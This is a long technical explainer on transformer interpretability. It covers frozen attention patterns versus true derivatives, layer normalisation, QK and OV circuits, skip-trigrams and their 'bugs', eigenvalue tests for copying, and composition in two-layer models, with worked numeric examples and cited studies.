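Interpretability researchers often use derivatives to estimate how much a part of the input matters. The frozen map's derivative differs from the model's, even at the text used for the recording. In the squaring example, "multiply by 3" has slope 3, while the slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6. If we write $x^2$ as $a(x)\,x$ with $a(x) = x$, the product rule gives the slope $a(x) + a'(x)\,x = 3 + 3$, and freezing keeps only the first term.

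For a head, a small change $dx$ in the stream vectors changes the output by

$$dh_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, dx_j + \sum_j dA_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The first sum is the change in the values, which the frozen map keeps. The second is the change in the pattern, which it drops. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\sum_j dA_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, ds_{ij}\, W_{OV} (x_j - \bar x_i), \qquad \bar x_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\, x_k .$$

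Raising the score of position $j$ moves the output towards what that position supplies and away from the present average. The change in the score has a part for the query and a part for the key,

$$ds_{ij} = dx_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\, dx_j ,$$

so the full derivative has three terms. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) derives the same three terms for attention without a causal mask, in order to bound how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) finds the same division into a value part and a pattern part for a variant of attention that scores two positions by the distance between their vectors.

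In the example, one can turn A into C gradually by giving the first position a mixture, $1-\varepsilon$ parts A and $\varepsilon$ parts C. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the values change the logits at a rate of $(-1.5, 0, 1.5)$. The score of the first position falls at a rate of $\ln 3$, so its weight falls at a rate of $\ln 3 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.206$. This adds $(-0.41, 0.21, 0)$. Extrapolating all the way to $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a third estimate for the text "C B":

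| Logits after "B" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A B", real model | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "C B", real model | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "C B", patterns frozen on "A B" | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| "C B", extrapolated from the derivative at "A B" | −0.41 | 0.46 | 2.5 |

The derivative is exact for very small changes, but replacing a token is a large change. Here, extrapolating from the derivative gives a better estimate than the frozen map for B and a worse one for A. Neither estimate is right for C, because the actual weight on "C" falls while the position's contribution to C rises, and both estimates leave out the product of these two changes.

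In practice, a second run is unnecessary. A program can run the model once and then compute derivatives backwards while treating the attention patterns as constants. This operation, called a stop-gradient, gives the coefficients of the frozen map. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses it to trace how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at an answer. The paper compares the resulting simplified model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. However, a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the value and the slope at that point, while a map with frozen patterns matches only the value. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also computes its derivatives with the non-linearities frozen and describes the result as the spread of a small change through a fixed computation graph.

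How much the missing term matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines experiments that replace a model's internal state on one input with its state on another. When the experiment swapped the whole state vector, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect, so little of it ran through changes in attention. But when an intervention swapped only a part of the state chosen by training, its side effects, those outside the route under study, ran largely through the attention weights at the position where the researchers read the result.

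### When the derivative misses the pattern too

The true derivative includes the pattern term, but the softmax often makes that term tiny. With two positions, the sensitivity of a weight $a$ to its score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.19 for a weight of 0.75 and 0.001 for a weight of 0.999. At 0.999 the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in the scores hardly affect the weights.

Suppose the score for "A" in the example were 7 instead of $\ln 3$. The head would give "A" a weight of 0.9991. Extrapolating from the derivative predicts that replacing "A" with C, which has score 0, would lower this weight by about 0.006, but the weight actually falls to 0.5. The true derivative is now almost equal to that of the frozen map, but this agreement is misleading because both leave out why the head attended to "A".

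An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The head attends to that following token because of the token before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that if it attends confidently, the derivative with respect to the key is small, so a method based on derivatives gives little credit to the token that determined where the head attended.

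The same problem affects attribution patching, a fast method that uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector. *AtP\** (2024) reports many false negatives, which are parts of the model that matter but receive a low estimate, especially among queries and keys. Its correction recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and uses the linear approximation only for what comes after. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model. Saturation also occurs at small attention weights. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a position with a small weight $\alpha$ gains a large one only after its score has risen by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

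Even without saturation, the pattern term can vanish. In the text "A A B", suppose the head splits its attention equally between the two copies of "A" and ignores "B". Both copies supply the same vector, so $x_j - \bar x_i$ is zero for each, and shifting attention between them changes nothing. If a researcher removes the score of one copy, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. Removing one score at a time would suggest that neither copy matters, and the effect appears only when both are removed. The frozen map assigns half of the head's contribution to each copy, which describes this output reasonably but doesn't show that one copy would have been enough.

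### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation, which the idealised model leaves out, adds a second non-linearity. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, because it amounts to multiplying $x$ by the fixed matrix $\text{Id} - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is linear as well, and $\beta$ is a bias. All of this can go into the neighbouring weight matrices. What remains is the division by $\sigma$, which depends on the input.

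To keep the map linear one must therefore record $\sigma$ in the first run too and hold it fixed in the second. The recorded values fit neatly into the path notation. Each position has its own $\sigma$, so the division by it acts on positions and belongs to the left of the $\otimes$. Let $S$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries $1/\sigma_i$, with one such matrix for each layer and another, $S^f$, for the normalisation before the unembedding. The left factors of the paths in a two-layer model become

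| Path | Left factor with frozen normalisation |
|---|---|
| Direct path | $S^f$ |
| First-layer head only | $S^f A^{h_1} S^1$ |
| Second-layer head only | $S^f A^{h_2} S^2$ |
| Both heads | $S^f A^{h_2} S^2 A^{h_1} S^1$ |

Every path contains $S^f$, so this factor doesn't affect comparisons between paths at the same position, but the other $S$ factors do. If the stream's standard deviation triples between the first layer and the second, a second-layer head needs weights three times as large to have the same effect on the logits. So the weights alone don't show which of two paths through different layers matters more. The values recorded on a single text do show this, but the answer may differ on another text. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem in the first layer, where $\sigma$ depends only on the token, by normalising every column of the embedding matrix in advance.

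Freezing $\sigma$ has the same limitation as freezing a pattern. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). They computed each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit in two ways. The first used the recorded $\sigma$ of the last normalisation. The second subtracted the head's output from the final stream vector, let the model compute a new $\sigma$, and took the difference in the logit. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two results differed on average by 49% of the average size of the second (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). As with deleting a token, the first result is a share of the existing logit, while the second is the effect of a removal, which also changes the scale of everything else in the stream.

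A more radical solution is to remove the division. Baroni and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over many tokens, in all four sizes of GPT-2. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models, so they replaced one normalisation at a time and continued training in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total. They also added a penalty on variation in $\sigma$ across positions. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had already removed the division from GPT-2 Small.

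The harm from removing normalisation is measured as a rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 10%. All four models without normalisation were trained further on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and did better on it than the original GPT-2. The fairer comparison there is with control models that had the same extra training but kept their normalisation. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the original models had the lowest loss and serve as the baseline.

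| Model without layer normalisation | Rise in loss, OpenWebText (against control) | Rise, filtered Pile (against original) | Rise, full Pile (against original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.03 | 0.03 | about 128 |

The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. The enormous figure for GPT-2 XL comes from very few sequences, on which the model is confidently wrong, and its median loss on the full Pile is close to the original's. Baroni and colleagues describe the harm to performance as small, citing the rise of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL. The table supports this for ordinary text, but less so for unusual text. Longer training didn't close the gap to the control models, and all the altered models were overconfident.

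Without the division, the two ways of measuring a head's contribution to the logits agree exactly, and the 49% error disappears. But attribution patching does not become more accurate. This suggests that its errors come from other non-linearities rather than from layer normalisation, which many researchers had blamed. GPT-2 contains both softmaxes and MLP layers, so the experiment doesn't show which are responsible.

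### Explaining the patterns themselves

Ameisen and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own method, which is that freezing the attention patterns leaves out the part most in need of explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With frozen patterns, their analysis attributed this answer to the earlier word "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the analysis traced the answer "B" back to the letter B among the options, but did not show how the model had recognised the right option. They write that in many such cases the result was essentially useless.

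Elhage and colleagues treat the patterns as a second problem, to be solved with the QK circuits. This loses nothing in a one-layer model. In the three-token example, the row for "B" of the QK circuit has the entries $\ln 3$, 0 and 0 for the source tokens A, B and C. These entries give attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the text "C B" without running the model, and the OV circuit then gives the correct logits. In deeper models, the scores also depend on what earlier heads wrote into the queries and keys, so the second problem becomes harder with depth.

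The scores can still be split into parts, because they are linear in the query for a fixed key and linear in the key for a fixed query. If the stream vector at the destination is a sum of components $f_a$ and the one at the source a sum of components $g_b$, then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a^\top\, W_{QK}\, g_b .$$

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to features, which are directions in the stream that correspond to recognisable concepts. In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that carried "Sally" forward had high scores because some pairs of features matched names in general and others matched names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their scores. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead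 of repeating "Sally".

To get this effect, they had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that without freezing, later heads compensate by attending to new positions. If so, freezing makes an intervention look more effective than it is when the patterns are free to change.

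The number of pairs is a practical problem because a hundred components on each side give 10,000 terms for a single score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the few subspaces of the queries and keys that carry a given kind of information, and measures how much of the score those subspaces leave unexplained.

Even a full explanation of the scores would not explain the attention pattern, because a score matters only relative to the others in its row. In the text "C B", the token "C" gets half the attention because its score equals that of "B". With a score of 0 against a competitor's 5, it would get very little. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain this competition and that they have to look for inhibiting effects by hand. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language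 Models* (2026) includes the competition in its attributions by identifying what would change the actual attention weight. In three language models given the task of completing a sentence with the name it had not repeated, this method found no single circuit for the task, as the heads that worked together varied with how the sentence was built.

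## Reading the weights of one-layer models

In a one-layer model, the heads read only token embeddings and positions, so the trained weights alone determine every head's QK and OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weight matrices for each circuit in models they had trained, then searched the results for large entries. These models typically have 12 heads of 64 dimensions, but one example has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, giving a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

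The direct path, $W_U W_E$, supplies the bigram statistics that the heads don't, so its entry for "Barack" and "Obama" doesn't give the frequency of that pair. Even in a model without heads, $W_U W_E$ could only approximate the bigram log-probabilities, because it has about 50,000 rows and columns but a rank of at most 768.

### Skip-trigrams

An entry of a head's QK circuit links a source token to a destination token, and an entry of its OV circuit links a source token to an output token. A QK entry and an OV entry with the same source token form a triple, "source … destination, output", which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. Any number of tokens can lie between the source and the destination, but the output comes directly after the destination.

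To find examples, they picked a source token and listed the destinations with the highest attention scores for it and the outputs whose logits it raises most. They chose sources that show interesting behaviour, but they also published unselected lists of the largest entries. Some of their examples are:

| Source | Destination | Output |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is, provides | perfect, super, absolute, pure |
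| lambda | a dollar sign and a backslash | lambda |
| nbsp | >& | nbsp |
| Ralph (with a space in front) | R | alph |
| Israel | K | nes |

*Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a set of notes on the paper, explains the row for "perfect". The four destination tokens attend strongly to "perfect", which mostly raises the logit of "perfect" itself and, to a lesser extent, those of "super", "absolute" and "pure". So an earlier "perfect" makes another one more likely after "This looks".

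The next two rows come from markup. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, a backslash starts a command, and a text that has already used "lambda" is likely to use the command "\lambda". HTML, the language of web pages, writes a non-breaking space as an ampersand followed by "nbsp".

The row for "Ralph" reflects how the tokenizer splits words. The tokenizer usually merges a space into the word that follows, so " Ralph" is one token. When the name comes directly after an opening quotation mark, there is no space, and the tokenizer splits it into "R" and "alph". The head attends from "R" back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". This resembles what induction heads do in two-layer models, but it works only for the fragments in the table.

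"Israel … K, nes" makes sense only if you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. For puzzling cases like this, Elhage and colleagues recommend typing the words into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions. The table's entries are facts about the model, but explaining them can require knowledge of the world, the tokenizer or the training text.

A few heads respond mainly to position, for example one that attends either to the present token or to the one before it. The token-by-token QK circuit doesn't explain this pattern, which comes from the position vectors that the model adds before computing queries and keys. If these vectors consist of pairs $(\sin \omega i, \cos \omega i)$ for several frequencies $\omega$, moving by one position rotates each pair by a fixed angle. $W_{QK}$ can include such a rotation, and the score for a destination $i$ and a source $j$ then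 contains the terms

$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i - j - 1)\big) ,$$

which all reach their maximum at $j = i - 1$. The head can therefore find the previous token without any information about which token it is.

### Copying and the eigenvalue test

In most of these examples, the output repeats or completes the source. Elhage and colleagues report that most heads in their one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for this kind of copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, while the QK circuit limits attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. They describe this as a primitive form of in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve later predictions.

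Copying can also favor the wrong token. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives the sentence "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", which should continue with "day". A head that attends from "hot" to "dog" raises the logit of "dog", because "hot dog" is a common phrase. In a one-layer model, the head has no information about how the text used "dog" earlier. The direct path and the other heads may still outweigh this increase.

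Copying maps a token to itself, so one can look for it with eigenvectors. Let $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ be a head's OV circuit. A vector $v$, representing a weighted mix of tokens, is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to the mix raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions.

For a vocabulary with only the tokens "dog" and "dogs", a copying head might have the OV circuit

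$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Suppose there are two tokens, and each raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues 3, for the mix $(1, 1)$, and 1, for the contrast $(1, -1)$. If each token instead raised only the other's logit by 1, the eigenvalues would be 1 and −1. In a trained model, most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they contrast two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. A positive eigenvalue means that tokens in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other.

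Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 × 50,000 matrix directly would be very expensive, but the low rank of the OV circuit offers a shortcut. Let $F = W_U W_O$, which has 64 columns, and $G = W_V W_E$, which has 64 rows. Then $M = FG$, while the product in the opposite order, $GF$, is only a $64 \times 64$ matrix. If $FGv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \neq 0$, then

$$GF\,(Gv) = G\,(FGv) = \lambda\,(Gv) .$$

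$Gv$ cannot be zero, because multiplying it by $F$ gives $\lambda v$, which is non-zero. So $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $GF$, and the same argument works in the other direction. $M$ and $GF$ therefore have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and all remaining eigenvalues of $M$ are zero. To find the non-zero eigenvalues, a program has to process only the 4,096 entries of $GF$ instead of the 2.5 billion entries of $M$.

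Positive eigenvalues are informative only if they are unlikely to arise by chance. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues use Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent, normally distributed random numbers. These matrices have on average as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many of their eigenvalues are complex. The theory of Ginibre matrices doesn't strictly apply to OV circuits, which are products of several matrices, but the eigenvalues of the untrained models' OV circuits had a similar distribution. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the expanded matrices.

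They warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. The following matrix, with invented numbers, has the eigenvalues 1 and 2:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{bmatrix} .$$

Its first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 3. The eigenvectors $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$ point in almost the same direction, so neither describes what happens to a single token. If all non-zero eigenvalues are positive, tokens still raise their own logits on average, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the effect of one token on its own logit.

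One could also examine the diagonal, or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues tried such measures and found that they also pointed to copying, but they consider none of them a robust definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the words themselves, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms.

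### Skip-trigram "bugs"

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two separate tables. For a source $a$, a destination $b$ and an output $c$, its contribution to the logit has roughly the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c) ,$$

where $f_1$ is the attention weight and $f_2$ the entry of the OV circuit. No factor depends on the destination and the output together. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted combinations bugs and found them often, although they think the arrangement is probably a good trade for the model overall.

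For a fixed source, the factored form implies

$$f(\text{in}, \text{mind})\, f(\text{at}, \text{bay}) = f(\text{in}, \text{bay})\, f(\text{at}, \text{mind}) .$$

With both wanted entries equal to 4, the product of the unwanted entries must be 16, so neither can be zero.

To see the effect on predictions, suppose that "in" and "at" both give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and that the OV circuit's column for "keep" has 5 for "mind", 5 for "bay" and 0 for "the". The head then adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay" after either destination. Suppose also that the direct path gives these three outputs the logits $(1, 0, 5)$ after "in" and $(0, 1, 5)$ after "at". If nothing else contributes and there are no other outputs, the probabilities are:

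| Text | Logits (mind, bay, the) | mind | bay | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in", without "keep" | (1, 0, 5) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| "keep … in" | (5, 4, 5) | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% |
| "keep … at" | (4, 5, 5) | 15.5% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| "keep … in", direct path corrected | (5, 1, 5) | 49.5% | 0.9% | 49.5% |
| "in", without "keep", direct path corrected | (1, −3, 5) | 1.8% | 0.03% | 98.2% |

The direct path makes "mind" more likely than "bay" after "in", and "bay" more likely than "mind" after "at". The head makes both much more likely relative to "the" but doesn't change their odds against each other. The model therefore gives "bay" a probability of 15.5% after "keep … in".

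In the last two rows, training has lowered the direct path's logit for "bay" after "in" by 3. This almost removes the error, but the direct path depends only on the present token, so the correction applies even in texts without "keep". In a text about a van parked "in bay 4", for example, "bay" becomes about 20 times less likely. The direct path can set general preferences for what follows each token, but it cannot make "keep" favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at".

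Additional heads can do this. One head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and raise "mind", while another attends to it only from "at" and raises "bay". The logits for "keep … in" would then be $(5, 0, 5)$, giving "bay" a probability of 0.3%. But as *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* points out, a source token may have more skip-trigrams than the model has heads, so they cannot each have their own head. The model may instead spread several skip-trigrams over the same group of heads, which is called attention head superposition.

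### Attention to pairs of tokens

Changing the architecture can remove the constraint. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, discuss the skip-trigram bug as a motivation for HyperAttention, in which a head attends to pairs of positions. An ordinary head computes $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A third-order HyperAttention head computes

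$$\sum_{j \le k} A_{ijk}\, v_{jk} ,$$

where both the weight and the value depend on the tokens at $j$ and $k$. One member of the pair can be the destination itself. The pair "keep" and "in" can therefore have a value that raises only "mind", and the pair "keep" and "at" one that raises only "bay".

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared one-layer, one-head models on OpenWebText with a 256-token window. Standard attention reached a perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) of 62.28, and HyperAttention reached 51.26. A version with separate weights for the two members of a pair, and slightly more parameters, reached 48.50. The last two models' average losses were about 0.19 and 0.25 lower than that of standard attention.

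These gains are large, but they don't show how much skip-trigram bugs hurt predictions. Attending to pairs can help in many other ways, and the baseline had only one head, so it could not split conflicting skip-trigrams across heads. All the models also had MLP layers. The computation for attending to pairs grows with the cube of the text length unless it is approximated. The last of 256 positions can attend to 256 single positions but 32,896 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026) keeps ordinary attention and runs a three-way version in parallel.

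An MLP layer can also combine the source and destination tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) uses a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of the residual stream. At the destination, the stream contains both the current token's embedding and what a head has moved there from the source. Their product gives each output token a table of source–destination pairs, which one can read from the weights. In a one-layer model's table for quotation marks, 99 of the 100 largest entries for one head are a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or a colon.

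### Where the tables come from

The entries of these tables must reflect statistics of the training text, but reading the weights doesn't show which ones. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights early in training. They study attention-only transformers with one head per layer and a stream as wide as the vocabulary, so every weight matrix except the one for position is already a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table.

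If all weights start near zero, one term dominates the gradient at first. Adding up this term over $s$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$ gives the weights in closed form. For the output matrix, which also serves as the direct path, the result is

$$W_O \approx s\eta\, \bar B, \qquad \bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|} .$$

$P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, $P(j \mid i)$ is the frequency with which $j$ directly follows $i$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. So the direct path begins as a table of bigram frequencies, with a constant subtracted from each row to make it sum to zero.

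The value matrix also depends on a context table $\bar\Phi$. Its entry $\bar\Phi_{ij}$ measures how often $j$ occurs anywhere before $i$ in the same text, again after centring. Apart from constant factors, the head's OV circuit is

$$\bar\Phi^\top\, \bar B^\top \bar B ,$$

with source tokens on the rows, since Im and colleagues write tokens as rows. Reading from left to right, $\bar\Phi^\top$ leads from a source token to the words that tend to come later, for example from "pond" to "fish". The matrix $\bar B^\top \bar B$ then spreads the effect to words that follow the same tokens as "fish" does and could take its place.

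This formula may explain where copying comes from, although Im and colleagues do not present it that way. In their training text, "fish" is among the words most strongly associated with a later "fish", because a story that mentions fish once tends to mention it again. A head whose OV circuit follows these statistics will raise the logit of "fish" when it attends to "fish".

The output matrix grows linearly with the number of training steps, the value matrix roughly with the square, and the query-key matrix roughly with the fourth power, so at first the head averages almost evenly over the text. It then begins to favour source tokens that, given the current values and outputs, help predict the token after the destination.

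The theorem guarantees these formulas only at the very start of training. With $L$ layers and texts of $T$ tokens, $s\eta$ may not exceed the smaller of $5/(8\sqrt{T})$ and $1/(12L)$. In their main experiment, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on 200-token texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, using only the 3,000 most frequent words. At their learning rate of 0.005, the limit is five steps. In practice the formulas held much longer. The cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.998 for all 100 passes through the data.

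With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the loss from a uniform guess among 3,000 words, to 5.35. The model was still a poor predictor, since a loss of 5.35 means a typical probability of about 1 in 210 for the correct word. In Pythia-1.4B, a full language model with public training checkpoints, the correlations between tokens matched the formulas closely at first and then diverged from them, starting in the earlier layers. The formulas therefore explain how such tables begin, but a fully trained table may not keep this form.

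### How far this amounts to understanding

Elhage and colleagues say they understand one-layer models in the way one might understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what a query does. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the models contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

The OV circuit of one head has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read. In a model with 12 heads, the QK circuits, OV circuits and direct path make 25 tables of this size, with about 62 billion entries in total. These are all computed from roughly 79 million weights, so the tables must be highly redundant. Elhage and colleagues were optimistic that some matrix decomposition would summarise them well, but had not found one that clearly did.

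A single entry also doesn't always have a clear meaning. If two heads attend from "in" to "keep" with the same weight, they can raise the logit of "mind" by 4 and 0, by 2 and 2, or by 6 and −2, with the same result. An entry of zero may mean only that another head raises the logit. The same problem occurs in regressions with correlated variables. It may be common in practice, since researchers at Anthropic later reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread finding significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models.

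Attention scores also can't be compared between destination tokens, because adding a constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Suppose that "is" has a score of 5 for "perfect" and for 99 other tokens, while "looks" has a score of 3 for "perfect" and 0 for the others. "Is" has the higher score for "perfect" but gives it only 1% of its attention, compared with 17% for "looks". The lists of skip-trigrams rank destinations by their scores for a given source, so they are affected by this problem. Elhage and colleagues mention it and see no clearly correct way to normalise the scores.

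The comparison with a linear regression has another limit. In a regression on skip-trigrams, each source token would add a fixed amount to each logit for a given destination token. In an attention head, the amount also depends on the other tokens in the context, because the head divides its attention among them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but the consequences are larger than they discuss there.

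Suppose every text consists of a name, a colour and a question mark. The next token is "yes" after "Anna red?" and "Ben blue?", and "no" after "Anna blue?" and "Ben red?". In a sum of skip-trigrams, the name, the colour and the question mark would each add a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The total would have to be positive for both "yes" texts and negative for both "no" texts. But the two "yes" texts together contain the same tokens as the two "no" texts, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and no sum of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

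A one-layer model with two heads can answer "yes" for Anna with red or Ben with blue, and "no" for the other two pairs. At the question mark, one head gives "Ben" an attention score of 20, either colour a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0. Its OV circuit raises the logit of "yes" for "red" and "no" for "blue", and adds nothing for "Ben". If "Ben" is present, that token gets almost all the attention, so the head adds almost nothing. If "Anna" is present instead, the colour gets almost all the attention, and the head raises the right answer. The other head swaps the names and reverses the effects of the colours, so it raises the right answer when "Ben" is present.

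All of this is in the two heads' tables, but a search for large entries would miss it. The search would find "red … ?, yes" in one head and "red … ?, no" in the other, but the entry that determines which one prevails, the high score for a name, leads to no output. Whether trained models rely on such competition depends on which tokens occur together in real texts. The tables include pairs that never occur, and they don't show how much each entry matters for the model's predictions. For instance, Elhage and colleagues left open how much loss the skip-trigram bugs cause, and measuring it would require running the model on text.

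## Reading the weights of two-layer models

The tables for the paths do not fully explain a two-layer model. A second-layer head computes its attention pattern from a residual stream that the first-layer heads have already written to, so its attention to a token can depend on the tokens next to it. Elhage and colleagues therefore expand the second-layer attention scores by the same multiplication they use for the logits.

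### Expanding an attention score

After the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads:

$$x_i^1 = W_E\, t_i + \sum_{h \in H_1} \sum_{a \le i} A^h_{ia}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_a .$$

A second-layer head gives the pair of positions $i$ and $j$ the score $s_{ij} = (x_i^1)^\top W_{QK}\, x_j^1$. Both vectors are sums, so multiplying out gives four kinds of terms. For first-layer heads $g$ and $h$, they are:

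| Used at the destination $i$ | Used at the source $j$ | Contribution to $s_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own embedding | Own embedding | $t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j$ |
| Output of $g$ | Own embedding | $\sum_a A^g_{ia}\, t_a^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{OV}^{g\top} W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j$ |
| Own embedding | Output of $h$ | $\sum_b A^h_{jb}\, t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_b$ |
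| Output of $g$ | Output of $h$ | $\sum_{a,b} A^g_{ia} A^h_{jb}\, t_a^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{OV}^{g\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_b$ |

With 12 first-layer heads, each side has 13 components, so every second-layer head has 169 such terms. In each term, the matrix in brackets is a vocabulary-by-vocabulary table of scores for pairs of tokens.

Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ and $A_k$ are the attention patterns that brought information to the destination and source positions, respectively, and $W$ is a matrix over token pairs. When a position uses its own embedding, its pattern is the identity, so the third row of the table becomes $\text{Id} \otimes A^h \otimes \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$.

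Without layer normalisation, this sum equals the score exactly, apart from the terms added by the position vectors. The first-layer patterns in the sum follow from the first-layer QK circuits, so one can work out the second-layer patterns from the weights and the text alone.

### Three kinds of composition

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. A head reads the stream through three matrices, so the earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries through $W_Q$ (Q-composition), its keys through $W_K$ (K-composition), or its values through $W_V$ (V-composition). In the table above, the second row is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the fourth is both. The table omits V-composition because V-composition affects what the later head moves, not where that head attends.

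V-composition adds a path to the logits, the virtual attention head described earlier, because moving information twice is again a movement of information.

Q- and K-composition add no paths, because the scores go through a softmax before they affect anything else. If a term adds 2 to the score of one source, that source's attention weight rises by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to every other source in the row. The new weight applies to every path through the second-layer head. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each second-layer head has 13 such paths, one through that head alone and 12 that first pass through a first-layer head. Q- and K-composition change the left factor of these 13 terms but not their weight factors.

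Freezing the attention patterns thus hides Q- and K-composition but not V-composition. For this reason Taylor considers V-composition the simplest of the three.

### How an induction head works

The small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied used composition mainly to form induction heads. In the text "X Y Z X", for example, the next token should be Y because Y followed X earlier.

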